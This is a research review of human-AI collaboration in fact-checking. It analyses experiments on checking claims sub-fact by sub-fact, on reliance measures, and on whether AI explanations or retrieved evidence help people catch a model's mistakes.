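The final verdict is often a group decision too. One Polish organisation publishes an article only if everyone on the team agrees, to guard against bias.

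Fact-checkers do write lists. The same organisation opens its articles with a list of arguments that must fully justify the rating, and the team keeps working until they do. But the team writes this list at the end of its research, a process another participant called chaotic, while an automated splitter has to write its list at the beginning.

The participants were also specific about what a tool should show them:

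- the sources it checked, the search terms it used and why it chose the evidence
- the exact passage, video frame or stretch of audio behind a verdict
- the reason for any uncertainty, such as a report by a scientist with several retracted papers, since a bare score of 65 or 74 meant little to them
- the data and languages the system was trained on, which seven of the ten wanted to know
- enough detail for readers to repeat the check themselves

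Labelled sub-facts with linked passages would meet the second requirement and part of the first. Meeting the others requires a record of the search and information about the system.

### Who decides what is implied?

A defender of splitting can reply that the list can include implied sub-facts. ClaimDecomp shows that people can write them, and a verifier can check many of them like any others, but it is difficult to choose which ones to include.

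If the list contains only the two sub-facts Biden stated, the strict rule gives the verdict "supported". Adding a third, "the two figures cover comparable periods", changes the verdict to "refuted" without any new information about crime. PolitiFact rated the claim "half-true", which matches neither verdict. So whoever writes the list of sub-facts can determine the verdict before anyone checks them.

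The speaker is a poor judge of what a claim implies, because an implied sub-fact doesn't follow logically from the words, so the speaker can always deny it. Asking what the audience would conclude is more promising. Aly and colleagues did something similar when they told annotators to refute claims that would have misled them. But audiences differ, and all ten fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* considered it impossible to predict what a reader already knows.

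A language model can suggest implications that people overlook. The sub-fact about Trump's responsibility for the murder rate is based on a question that one of the ClaimDecomp models generated and the human annotators had not included. The researchers considered such additions useful but less important than the annotators' own questions, and suggested that people and models could write the list together. Somebody would still have to reject implications that a reasonable listener wouldn't draw, or the checker could refute things the speaker never suggested.

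Keeping the two kinds of sub-fact separate would make that choice visible. The checker could apply the strict rule to the stated sub-facts, then report the implied ones next to the result and note who added them. A reader who thinks Biden was not making a comparison could disregard the implied ones. Some fact-checking organisations, including Full Fact and Pagella Politica, already publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can include this distinction. For Biden's claim, such a verdict might read, "Both figures are correct, but they cover different periods and different kinds of crime."

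## What happened when people checked sub-facts with an AI that was sometimes wrong?

People who checked composite claims with an AI's help gave the right verdict 62 to 71% of the time, depending on how the researchers organised the work. The AI alone was right on 70% of the same claims. In the experiment, by He and colleagues, 233 people each checked ten claims, including the GATS one. The AI's advice was wrong on three of them, and the researchers expected people who had judged the sub-facts themselves to be better at noticing these errors.

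### Ten claims and four ways of checking them

The claims came from FEVEROUS, and the AI was ProgramFC running on GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL. The researchers started with 1,127 claims that the system could check by splitting each into three sub-facts. It gave the right verdict on 67.7% of them. The researchers drew 40 of these claims at random, ten for each combination of a true or false claim with a "true" or "false" verdict. One researcher checked the splits by hand and kept 15 claims whose sub-facts were correct. The final ten claims, five true and five false, came from those 15.

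So participants never had to deal with a bad split, which a working system would sometimes give them. (The 25 discarded claims don't show how often, because half of the original 40 were claims the system had got wrong.)

Four mistakes on sub-facts led to the AI's three wrong verdicts. It rejected two true sub-facts of a true claim about the travel company Belmond, and it accepted the false sub-fact in each of two false claims. Two other claims each had a sub-fact that the retrieved passages couldn't settle, although the AI's answers there happened to be right.

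Everyone worked in two stages. They first gave their own answer from Wikipedia passages, which could be "uncertain". Then they saw the AI's advice and had to choose true or false. The four groups differed as follows:

- *One-step:* people saw all the passages on one page, judged the whole claim, and then saw only the AI's verdict.
- *Steps shown:* the first stage was the same, but the AI's verdict came with its three sub-facts and its answer to each.
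- *Step-by-step:* people judged each sub-fact on its own three passages. They then saw the AI's verdict, with its answers on the sub-facts next to their own.
- *Document rating:* people did the same as the step-by-step group and also rated every passage as useless, partial support, full support or contradiction. That made 90 ratings over the ten claims.

The participants were crowd workers from the website Prolific, and 71% had little or no fact-checking experience. They earned £4 plus 5p for each correct verdict, so a perfect score earned them an extra 50p.

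The researchers recruited 284 people and excluded 51 for failing an attention check, leaving data missing, finishing in under 15 minutes, or repeatedly agreeing with the AI at first and then switching to the opposite answer. The 15-minute minimum may have changed the make-up of the one-step group more than the others, because a quick, competent person could finish the one-step task in under 15 minutes much more easily than the 90 ratings.

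### How the study measures appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced the study's two measures of appropriate reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of chances to take correct advice that people use. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of chances to resist wrong advice that they use. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes them as ratios of counts, which in words are

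$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{starts wrong, AI right, ends right}}{\text{starts wrong, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{starts right, AI wrong, ends right}}{\text{starts right, AI wrong}}.$$

If a reader starts with the wrong answer on five claims where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on three of them, her RAIR is 0.6. If she starts with the right answer on two claims where the AI is wrong, and keeps it on one, her RSR is 0.5. A low RAIR means under-reliance on the AI, and a low RSR means over-reliance.

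As in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, people who share the AI's mistake from the start don't count as over-relying. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), one of the papers He and colleagues cite for their formulas, leaves out all cases of initial agreement because they don't clearly show reliance, but this hides many failures. When people in the one-step group started with the right answer and got wrong advice, they kept their answer 73% of the time, but the group's final verdicts were right on only 34% of all claims with wrong advice. Most of the mistakes on those claims probably came from people who didn't have the right answer to begin with.

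RSR is also a coarse measure here, because each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice. Somebody who started with the right answer on just one of those claims can only score 0 or 1. The standard deviations of 0.43 to 0.48 are close to 0.5, roughly the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1, so most people must have scored at or near 0 or 1.

It isn't clear what counted as the "first answer" in the two groups that judged sub-facts. The paper describes three judgements on sub-facts and a final verdict, but no first verdict on the whole claim, and it calculates people's initial confidence from the three sub-facts. If it calculated their first verdict in a similar way, RAIR and RSR don't start from the same kind of answer in every group. Raees and Papangelis note more generally that little research has tested whether such measures are valid across different subjects. Measuring the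 accuracy of the final verdicts avoids these problems.

### The one-step group did best

| | One-step | Steps shown | Step-by-step | Document rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final verdicts | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Final verdicts that match the AI's | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

He et al. predicted that the step-by-step workflow would lead to more appropriate reliance than the one-step workflow, but it didn't. The one-step group had the highest average on both measures, although the differences in RAIR could be due to chance. Its accuracy was significantly higher than that of the two middle groups, which were more accurate than the document-rating group. No group clearly beat the AI's 70% accuracy, since a one-point lead is too small to be meaningful with ten claims.

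The researchers also predicted that showing the AI's steps would make people rely on it more, and they report that it did. The evidence for this is mixed. Agreement with the AI rose only from 80% to 83%. The researchers call that difference significant, but the pairwise comparison in their table doesn't show a significant difference between the two groups. The fall in RSR from 0.73 to 0.47 is better evidence, because it means people gave up more of their own correct answers when they could see the AI's answers on the sub-facts.

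Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something similar with used cars. In their experiment, 240 people judged prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw a separate assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. People still followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

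The comparison is limited because a photograph and a list of specifications both bear on one price, while the three sub-facts of a composite claim are about different things. A disagreement between the photograph and the specifications is a warning, but a mix of "true" and "false" answers about sub-facts is an ordinary reason to reject the claim. Showing the steps reduced accuracy most on the Belmond claim, from 33% to 15%. The AI's answers there were mixed because it had wrongly rejected two of the sub-facts.

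People can also like seeing an AI's steps without becoming more accurate. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of 22 people checking data-driven articles, participants trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning. In a questionnaire, He and colleagues found no reliable difference in trust between their groups, so the steps in their study seem to have changed people's verdicts more than their stated attitudes.

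### When the AI was wrong

The abstract by He and colleagues states that step-by-step checking can outperform one-step collaboration when the AI's advice is misleading. The results for each claim, as percentages of correct final verdicts, allow a closer look. The first three rows are the claims with misleading advice:

| Claim about | Truth | AI's advice | One-step | Steps shown | Step-by-step | Document rating |
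|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmond | true | false | 33.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| *Teldenia strigosa*, a moth | false | true | 9.3 | 8.3 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| The Travelling Church, a group of emigrants | false | true | 59.3 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 43.9 |
| Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief | true | true | 79.6 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Lewis Friedman's shows | true | true | 70.4 | 68.3 | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| The GATS | true | true | 94.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 87.7 |
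| Edgar McInnis's poetry | true | true | 98.1 | 100 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Tosi Fasinro, an athlete | false | false | 85.2 | 86.7 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| Stephanie Flanders at the BBC | false | false | 87.0 | 90.0 | 83.9 | 73.7 |
| The wild water buffalo | false | false | 90.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 73.7 |

(The paper's text gives 62 people for the steps-shown group and 60 for the step-by-step group, but the percentages fit only if it is the other way round. For example, 15.0% is 9 of 60 people and 14.5% is 9 of 62.)

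The paper doesn't average these results by type of claim. Doing so gives the following:

| | One-step | Steps shown | Step-by-step | Document rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice (3 claims) | 34.0 | 24.4 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
| Correct advice (7 claims) | 86.5 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| True claims (5) | 75.2 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| False claims (5) | 66.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 57.2 |

When the AI's advice was misleading, the step-by-step group did 10 points better than the group that only saw the AI's steps, but just 0.4 points better than the plain one-step group. The abstract's claim therefore holds if one-step collaboration includes showing the AI's steps. The simplest way to avoid the harm from showing the steps would be to leave them out. This worked about as well as step-by-step checking when the advice was misleading, and people were 7 points more accurate when the advice was correct.

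All four groups did worse than a coin toss on the misleading claims. Only one person in six got the moth claim right.

Whether step-by-step checking is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these averages stayed the same at every error rate, step-by-step checking would beat showing the steps once the AI was wrong on more than about 37% of claims. It would beat the plain one-step workflow only if the AI was wrong on more than about 94% of claims, and few people would consult an AI that was wrong that often.

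These calculations rest on ten claims, only three of which had misleading advice. The paper's significance tests treat the participants as a sample, so they indicate what other people might do with the same ten claims, but not what would happen with different claims. A single unusual claim can move an average over three claims by several points.

### A drift towards "false"

The step-by-step group did better than the one-step group on two of the three claims with misleading advice, and worse on the third. On the moth claim, which is false, 16 of 62 people in the step-by-step group reached the right verdict, compared with 5 of 54 in the one-step group. The step-by-step group was also slightly ahead on the Travelling Church claim, which is false too. On the Belmond claim, which is true, it was far behind, with 9 of 62 right compared with 18 of 54.

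Step-by-step checking helped when the AI wrongly said "true" and hurt when it wrongly said "false". This is what we would expect if checking simply made people more inclined to answer "false". If it had helped them notice bad advice, it should have helped on the Belmond claim as well.

The other claims fit this too. Compared with the one-step group, the step-by-step group was 12.3 points less accurate on true claims and 3.1 points more accurate on false ones. It answered "true" 47% of the time, against 54% for the one-step group. If the step-by-step group had only been more inclined to answer "false", its accuracy would have fallen on true claims by as much as it rose on false ones, since the study had five of each. The fall was about four times the rise, so the group must also have been worse at telling true claims from false ones.

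The strict rule's bias against true claims suggests why judging sub-facts might push people this way. In the two groups that judged sub-facts, people got 73% of them right. A checker with that accuracy, independent mistakes and a strict rule would be right on

$$0.73^3 = 39\% \text{ of true claims} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.27 \times 0.73^2 = 86\% \text{ of claims with one false sub-fact.}$$

The step-by-step group's actual results, 63% and 69%, are much closer together than the calculated ones. The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody told participants to use the strict rule, their mistakes may not have been independent, and they saw the AI's advice before they decided.

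Missing evidence may add to the effect. In the table, the one-step and step-by-step groups differ most on the true claim about Adrian Haynes, with 80% and 50% accuracy respectively. It is one of two claims with a sub-fact that couldn't be settled from the passages. Half of the step-by-step group rejected the claim, even though the AI's verdict and all three of its answers were correct. People who had just marked a sub-fact "uncertain" may have been reluctant to call the whole claim true. The other claim with an unsettled sub-fact, about Stephanie Flanders, was false, so the same reluctance would not have led to a wrong answer. Accuracy on that claim was only 3 points lower in the step-by-step group.

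The document-rating group fits this pattern less well. Those people also judged the sub-facts first, but they answered "true" 55% of the time, about as often as the one-step group. The ratings may have cancelled the drift, or the drift may be specific to these ten claims. The drift could plausibly explain part of the benefit on the two false claims with misleading advice, but ten claims are too few to establish this.

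He and colleagues offer a different explanation, that step-by-step checking makes people more critical. They point out that the two groups that judged sub-facts were quite confident at first, and that their confidence fell more than the other groups' did after they saw the AI's advice. But the comparison is uneven, because these two groups' initial figure is their average confidence in three sub-facts, while their final figure is their confidence in one verdict on the claim. A person who is 80% sure of each of three independent facts should be only 51% sure that all three are true, so some of the drop could have occurred without any AI.

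### The people judged the sub-facts alone

The experiment didn't measure how often a wrong AI answer on a sub-fact changes a person's mind about that sub-fact. People judged the sub-facts before they saw any of the AI's answers and didn't judge them again afterwards.

If a reader judges the GATS membership sub-fact correctly, sees the AI's verdict of "false" and then rejects the claim, the study records only that she followed that verdict, not whether she now doubts that sub-fact or still believes it and deferred to the AI on the claim as a whole.

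The paper calls people's accuracy on the sub-facts "appropriate reliance at intermediate steps". That name is misleading, since nobody can rely on advice they haven't seen. The figure of 73% measures how well untrained people judge short statements from three passages each. By the paper's notes on the ten claims, the AI was wrong on 4 of the 30 sub-facts, which makes it right on 87%. People who saw the AI's answers next to their own were therefore usually looking at answers better than theirs, although they had no way of knowing it. (The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because an "uncertain" counts as a mistake whenever the experts settled on true or false.)

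*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes closer to measuring the missing effect. A default judgment is a court's ruling against somebody who hasn't responded to a case. People reviewed these one legal requirement at a time, and some reviewers saw an AI recommendation on each requirement. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. Reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations that unassisted reviewers had avoided. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the gains from accepting correct recommendations were larger than the losses.

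The legal study's result is more encouraging than the fact-checking one, but the tasks and study designs differ. A legal reviewer checks the same known requirements in every case, while a fact-checker gets three new sub-facts with every claim. The legal study also compares assisted people with unassisted ones, so it measures how many wrong answers the AI adds overall but doesn't track how individuals change their minds.

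### Do careful step-checkers do better?

He and colleagues argue that step-by-step checking works when people do the steps properly. To test this, they split the people in the two groups that had judged sub-facts into a more accurate half ("high consideration") and a less accurate half ("low consideration"), based on those judgements. The more accurate half got 70% of the final verdicts right and the less accurate half 58%, a difference far too large to be chance.

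But this doesn't show that careful checking caused the better verdicts. The researchers formed the halves afterwards from people's results, so the halves differ in whatever makes someone good at the task, such as reading skill, background knowledge or motivation. Someone good at judging three statements from Wikipedia passages will probably also be good at judging the sentence that combines them, even in a one-step workflow. Using the label "consideration" means assuming that accuracy reflects effort, when it could just as well reflect ability.

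The halves may also differ in how many people had to rate the documents. Those who did were less accurate on the sub-facts than those who didn't, so if the researchers pooled the two groups before splitting them into halves, more of the document raters would have ended up in the lower half. Any other harm from the ratings would then also have affected that half more.

The comparison with the one-step group is also uneven, because it sets only the better half of the people who judged sub-facts against the entire one-step group. The two scored about the same, 70% and 71%, which He et al. take as support for the step-by-step workflow. A fairer comparison would use only the better half of the one-step group, which would presumably score above 71%.

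The two halves differed mainly in how they handled good advice. The upper half had a RAIR of 0.59 and the lower half 0.41, so the more accurate people more often switched when the AI was right and they were wrong. Their RSR was almost identical, at 0.56 and 0.55, so being good at the sub-facts didn't help people keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that relying on the intermediate steps enabled people to detect misleading advice, though RSR is such a coarse measure here that it could miss a moderate difference.

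The questionnaires don't help separate effort from ability. Self-reported fact-checking experience had no clear relation to accuracy, and people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about language models did slightly worse. A short test of checking skill before the experiment would have been more useful, because the researchers could then have compared people of similar ability across the four groups.

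### Why rating the documents made things worse

He and colleagues added the document ratings to make people look at the evidence properly. They modelled them on cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. But rating the documents made people less accurate on both the sub-facts and the final verdicts, and their ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

The researchers blame the workload. On NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt, the document-rating group reported significantly more mental demand than every other group and more frustration than the one-step group. The researchers suggest that this extra load outweighed any benefit of looking closely. They also think it made people less confident, so they relied on the AI more and accepted its wrong advice.

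The first part of this account is plausible. Ninety ratings for a flat £4 is tedious work, and tired people make more mistakes. The second part fits the results less well, because the document-rating group agreed with the AI less often than any other group. On the three misleading claims, it followed the AI 68% of the time, barely more than the 66% in the step-by-step group. Most of its lost accuracy was on claims where the AI was right. On the three false claims that the AI correctly rejected, the group's accuracy was 73%, compared with 86% in the step-by-step group, even though relying on the AI would have given people the right answer.

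The rating scale may have contributed to this group accepting so many false claims. It had two answers for support, partial and full, but only one for contradiction. A person who had marked several passages as partial support might have felt that the claim was mostly fine. This is a guess, and nobody has tested a scale with equal numbers of answers on each side.

The study also did not vary the workload separately from the ratings. Giving one group the same ratings on only three claims, or more time and pay, would show whether fatigue was the cause. He and colleagues suggest that such demanding workflows may be better suited to high-stakes decisions, where extra effort is easier to justify. That justification depends on the effort improving accuracy, which it did not do in their experiment.

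### Would the result be the same with a newer AI?

The system's two models are far behind those of October 2026, but a search found no replication of the experiment with newer models. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis, has a chapter on the study, but it reports the same data and results. The thesis lists the paper as under review for a 2026 conference.

A better model would give misleading advice less often. At the rates in this experiment, that would favour the one-step workflow, because step-by-step checking lowered accuracy most when the advice was correct. But people might also stop checking a better model's answers, and its remaining mistakes could be harder to spot than a wrong answer from Flan-T5 on a sub-fact that the passages contradict.

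Recent experiments on related tasks don't establish how well people check sub-facts with an AI that is sometimes wrong. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) had people check claims with a large reasoning model and compared this with ordinary dialogue. Participants rated the quality of the verdicts, the usefulness of the model's reasoning and the effort involved. These ratings are a poor measure of how often people override a wrong verdict.

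*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. On 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly, some people saw its two most likely answers and others got help with subtasks. When the AI was right, people who saw its top two answers were 25 percentage points more accurate than those who got subtask help. When it was wrong, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. As in the fact-checking experiment, people who got help with parts of a problem benefited less from the AI's correct answers and were not clearly better protected from its mistakes.

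The drift towards "false" is easier to test because doing so doesn't require a new experiment. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) published each participant's decisions in *User Interaction Dataset for paper "Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance"*. Somebody could use them to check whether the people who rejected the true claim about Adrian Haynes were the ones who had marked a sub-fact "uncertain".

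## Should people see the AI's verdict, its reasons or only its evidence?

People catch more of an AI's mistakes when they can read its evidence than when they have only its reasons. If they see only its verdict, they have almost nothing to check. Reasons are quicker to read than evidence, and they may do little harm when shown next to it.

Suppose the AI wrongly judges the sub-fact "all WTO members are parties to the GATS" to be false. The verdict is the word "false", perhaps with a certainty score. The reasons are a short defense of that verdict, which might include the claim that some countries joined the WTO late and never signed the agreement. The evidence is the passages the AI retrieved, such as the WTO's statement that all its members are signatories. A reader who sees only the reasons may find them plausible and has nothing to compare them with. She would notice the mistake if the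 search found the WTO's statement and she read it.

Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues could read the passages, so the results can't show how evidence compares with other kinds of help. But people gave up more of their own correct answers when they saw the AI's answers on the sub-facts.

### Three earlier experiments

In *Believe It or Not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) gave people a system that predicted whether claims were true. Correct predictions made people more accurate, and wrong ones often made them less accurate. People often did better with a wrong prediction when they could interact with it instead of just reading it.

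*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's explanations with search results in an experiment with 80 crowd workers. People who read explanations were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this problem, though they still did no better than with search results. Adding explanations to the search results didn't help either.

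DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,159 people in the US. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people got no fact-check, some got one written by humans, some always got one from ChatGPT 3.5, and some could click to see ChatGPT's. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones.

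Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them and by 0.3 when they could choose, and both changes could be due to chance. The effect on belief depended on what ChatGPT had answered:

| Headlines | ChatGPT's answer | Number | Change in belief when people had to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | true | 3 | no reliable change |
| True | unsure | 13 | no reliable change |
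| True | false | 4 | down 12.8 points |
| False | false | 18 | no reliable change |
| False | unsure | 2 | up 9.1 points |

ChatGPT's fact-checks in the table may have helped little because they rarely confirmed true headlines, rather than because people ignore fact-checks from an AI. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines. A newer model with web search would probably confirm more.

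The last row matters for abstention. Akhter and colleagues found that "unverified" labels did less harm than wrong ones when a language model combined the labels. Here people read the labels, and some may have taken "unsure" to mean "possibly true". The result comes from only two headlines, but it is a reason to test how people interpret an abstention before assuming it is harmless.

Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened them were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have opened the fact-checks mostly for headlines they already found believable, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks misled them.

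### Reasons with the evidence next to them

None of these results shows what explanations do when everyone can also see the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 crowd workers. Some of the research team had also interviewed fact-checkers for *Show Me the Work*. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. The verdict was wrong on half of the claims.

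The three groups saw different explanations. One explanation was about the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty.

- *Verdict explanation:* the text quoted the evidence and explained how it supported the verdict. For the windmill, it pointed out that the original quotation was about badly placed windmills, and that one on a good site could pay back its energy in three years or less.
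- *Uncertainty explanation:* the text listed phrases in the evidence that agreed or conflicted with the claim, and explained how each had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.
- *No explanation:* one sentence repeated the verdict and the score.

Participants then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They also marked what they had based each decision on, and could select more than one option.

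| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Difference, in points | 39.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| Decisions based on the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Decisions based on the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| People who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

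Across the groups, people used the evidence most often, in 68% of decisions. They used the AI's verdict in 41% and its certainty score in 31%. All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, only 10 to 28% of people clicked. Putting the passages on the same page probably explains much of the difference, although fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than the tasks in those studies.

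Explanations replaced some of this reading. People who had one were much less likely to open every document, yet they were about as good at telling right predictions from wrong ones as people without one. Neither type of explanation reliably increased reliance on wrong predictions. Verdict explanations may still have done some harm, because the group that saw them used wrong predictions 4 percentage points more often than the group without explanations. With about 70 people per group and four wrong predictions per person, the experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

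The result is also limited because participants could choose "do more research", and someone who always did so would never over-rely on the AI. Participants declined 64% of the wrong predictions, but some may have done so because they were unsure, without recognising the mistake. A fact-checker with a deadline has to choose a verdict, as the participants in He and colleagues' experiment did.

Warren and colleagues chose this design because people in their first trial sessions, who had to answer true or false, often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. This makes sense for a study of AI advice, but the early sessions also suggest that people who have good evidence and enough time may not need the verdict much.

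The certainty score affected people more than the explanations did. They used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty predictions were right no more often. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car study, people likewise relied more on the AI when its two assessments agreed, although agreement didn't make it more likely to be right. A certainty score is therefore worth showing only if somebody has checked that high scores go with correct answers.

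The documents didn't name their sources, because familiar names might have biased people. Participants wanted this information and tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style and its use of statistics. One participant reported siding with the AI when the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although the documents didn't identify them. Leaving out sources can therefore make a dubious page full of figures look more reliable than a sound one without any.

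### Reasons without the evidence

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result for explanations. Their 162 participants each judged whether 15 answers were correct. An AI had taken the answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, from three articles about threatened animals, and about 30% were incorrect. One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, the ranking formula that He and colleagues' system also used. The third saw a language model's explanation without the article.

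| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Incorrect answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If 30% of the answers are incorrect, $A$ is the share of correct judgements and $R$ is the share of answers accepted, then the share of incorrect answers that people catch is

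$$w = \frac{A - R + 0.3}{0.6}.$$

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. The explanation group accepted nearly every correct answer, but also about 60% of the incorrect ones. The passages group caught twice as many incorrect answers, but also rejected more of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, was about 82% with the article or the passages and 69% with the explanation.

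Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when the passages don't contain enough to confirm it. That may also be why many people in He and colleagues' experiment rejected the true claim about Adrian Haynes. If so, evidence makes people more cautious as well as better informed, and that caution leads them to reject true claims when the search finds too little evidence.

Which kind of help is best therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the rates in the last two rows stay the same but only 5 of every 100 answers are incorrect:

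| Per 100 answers, 5 of them incorrect | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers that people accept | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers that people reject | 8.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |
| Correct judgements | 90 | 84 | 95 |

The explanations now give the highest accuracy, though people using them still miss two to three times as many errors as people given the other kinds of help. Under the same assumption, explanations give the highest accuracy whenever the AI is wrong on less than about 18% of answers. They would suit someone who mainly wants to save time, but not a newsroom, where publishing a false claim is usually worse than rechecking a true one. The rates might also change, since people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

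The explanations in this experiment were unusually likely to mislead. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the incorrect ones, but told participants that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Some explanations still said that an incorrect answer was wrong, and participants could catch those errors by believing the explanation. For the other incorrect answers, they had only their general knowledge and the tone of the text to go on. The experiment is a good test of how convincing defences of wrong answers affect people, but an AI that wasn't told to justify every answer would probably have misled them less often.

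### Why the two experiments disagree

Warren and colleagues think their explanations caused no extra over-reliance because the explanations quoted the evidence, which made flawed arguments easier to spot. They may be right, and one participant reported finding errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. But everyone in their experiment could open the documents, while Irons and colleagues' explanation group had no source to open. That could account for the two studies' different results even if the explanations were no different, because an explanation that misquotes a document does little harm if the reader can open the document.

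The task matters too. Irons and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the groups on simple answers, such as the location of a study. The differences came from lists and summaries, where people with the article were more accurate than people with the explanation. People with passages also seemed less accurate than people with the article on these answers, but the difference was not significant.

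One of these longer answers listed predators, changes in spring weather, and the loss of eggs and chicks as the threats to a bird. This is effectively a composite claim, and splitting it would produce several simple statements. Passages worked as well as the whole article for simple answers, which modestly supports showing evidence separately for each sub-fact. However, this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the step-by-step workflow in He and colleagues' experiment showed evidence this way without making people more accurate.

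The experiments also offered different choices. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study who half believed an explanation could ask for more research, but those in the other study had to accept or reject the answer. This could easily have led more people to accept wrong answers in the other study. On present evidence, access to the source is probably the main cause, though the style of explanation and the choices offered may have contributed.

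### Better models don't necessarily give better reasons

One might expect this problem to shrink as models improve. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether more accurate models give reasons that make their remaining errors easier to catch. They needed a measure that doesn't reward a reader for agreeing with a model that is usually right. So they sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and by whether a reader judged it correctly without seeing the reasons. Their score is the average over the four groups:

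$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}}{4}.$$

Each $v$ is the share of answers in one group that readers judge correctly once they have the reasons. The groups are based on how readers judged the answers without the reasons. TP are correct answers they accepted, FN are correct answers they rejected, FP are incorrect answers they accepted, and TN are incorrect answers they rejected. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, no matter how good the model is.

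On five sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mostly because of their incorrect answers. After one small model was trained on people's preferences between answers, its score on the hardest-to-catch incorrect answers in school mathematics fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes all answers more fluent, including incorrect ones.

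Other language models did most of the judging, so the scores are only indirect evidence about people. The researchers compared these models with 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 84% of the answers correctly without the reasons and 81% with them, a difference of about four judgements. That is too small to show that seeing the reasons made the students less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped.

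Neither rewording the reasons nor adding statements of confidence made errors easier to catch, but new information did. For general knowledge, this information came from an external fact-check, and for mathematics, from comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem. That fits the experiments with people, where passages gave readers something to compare the AI's answer with.

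### Making a wrong step easier to find

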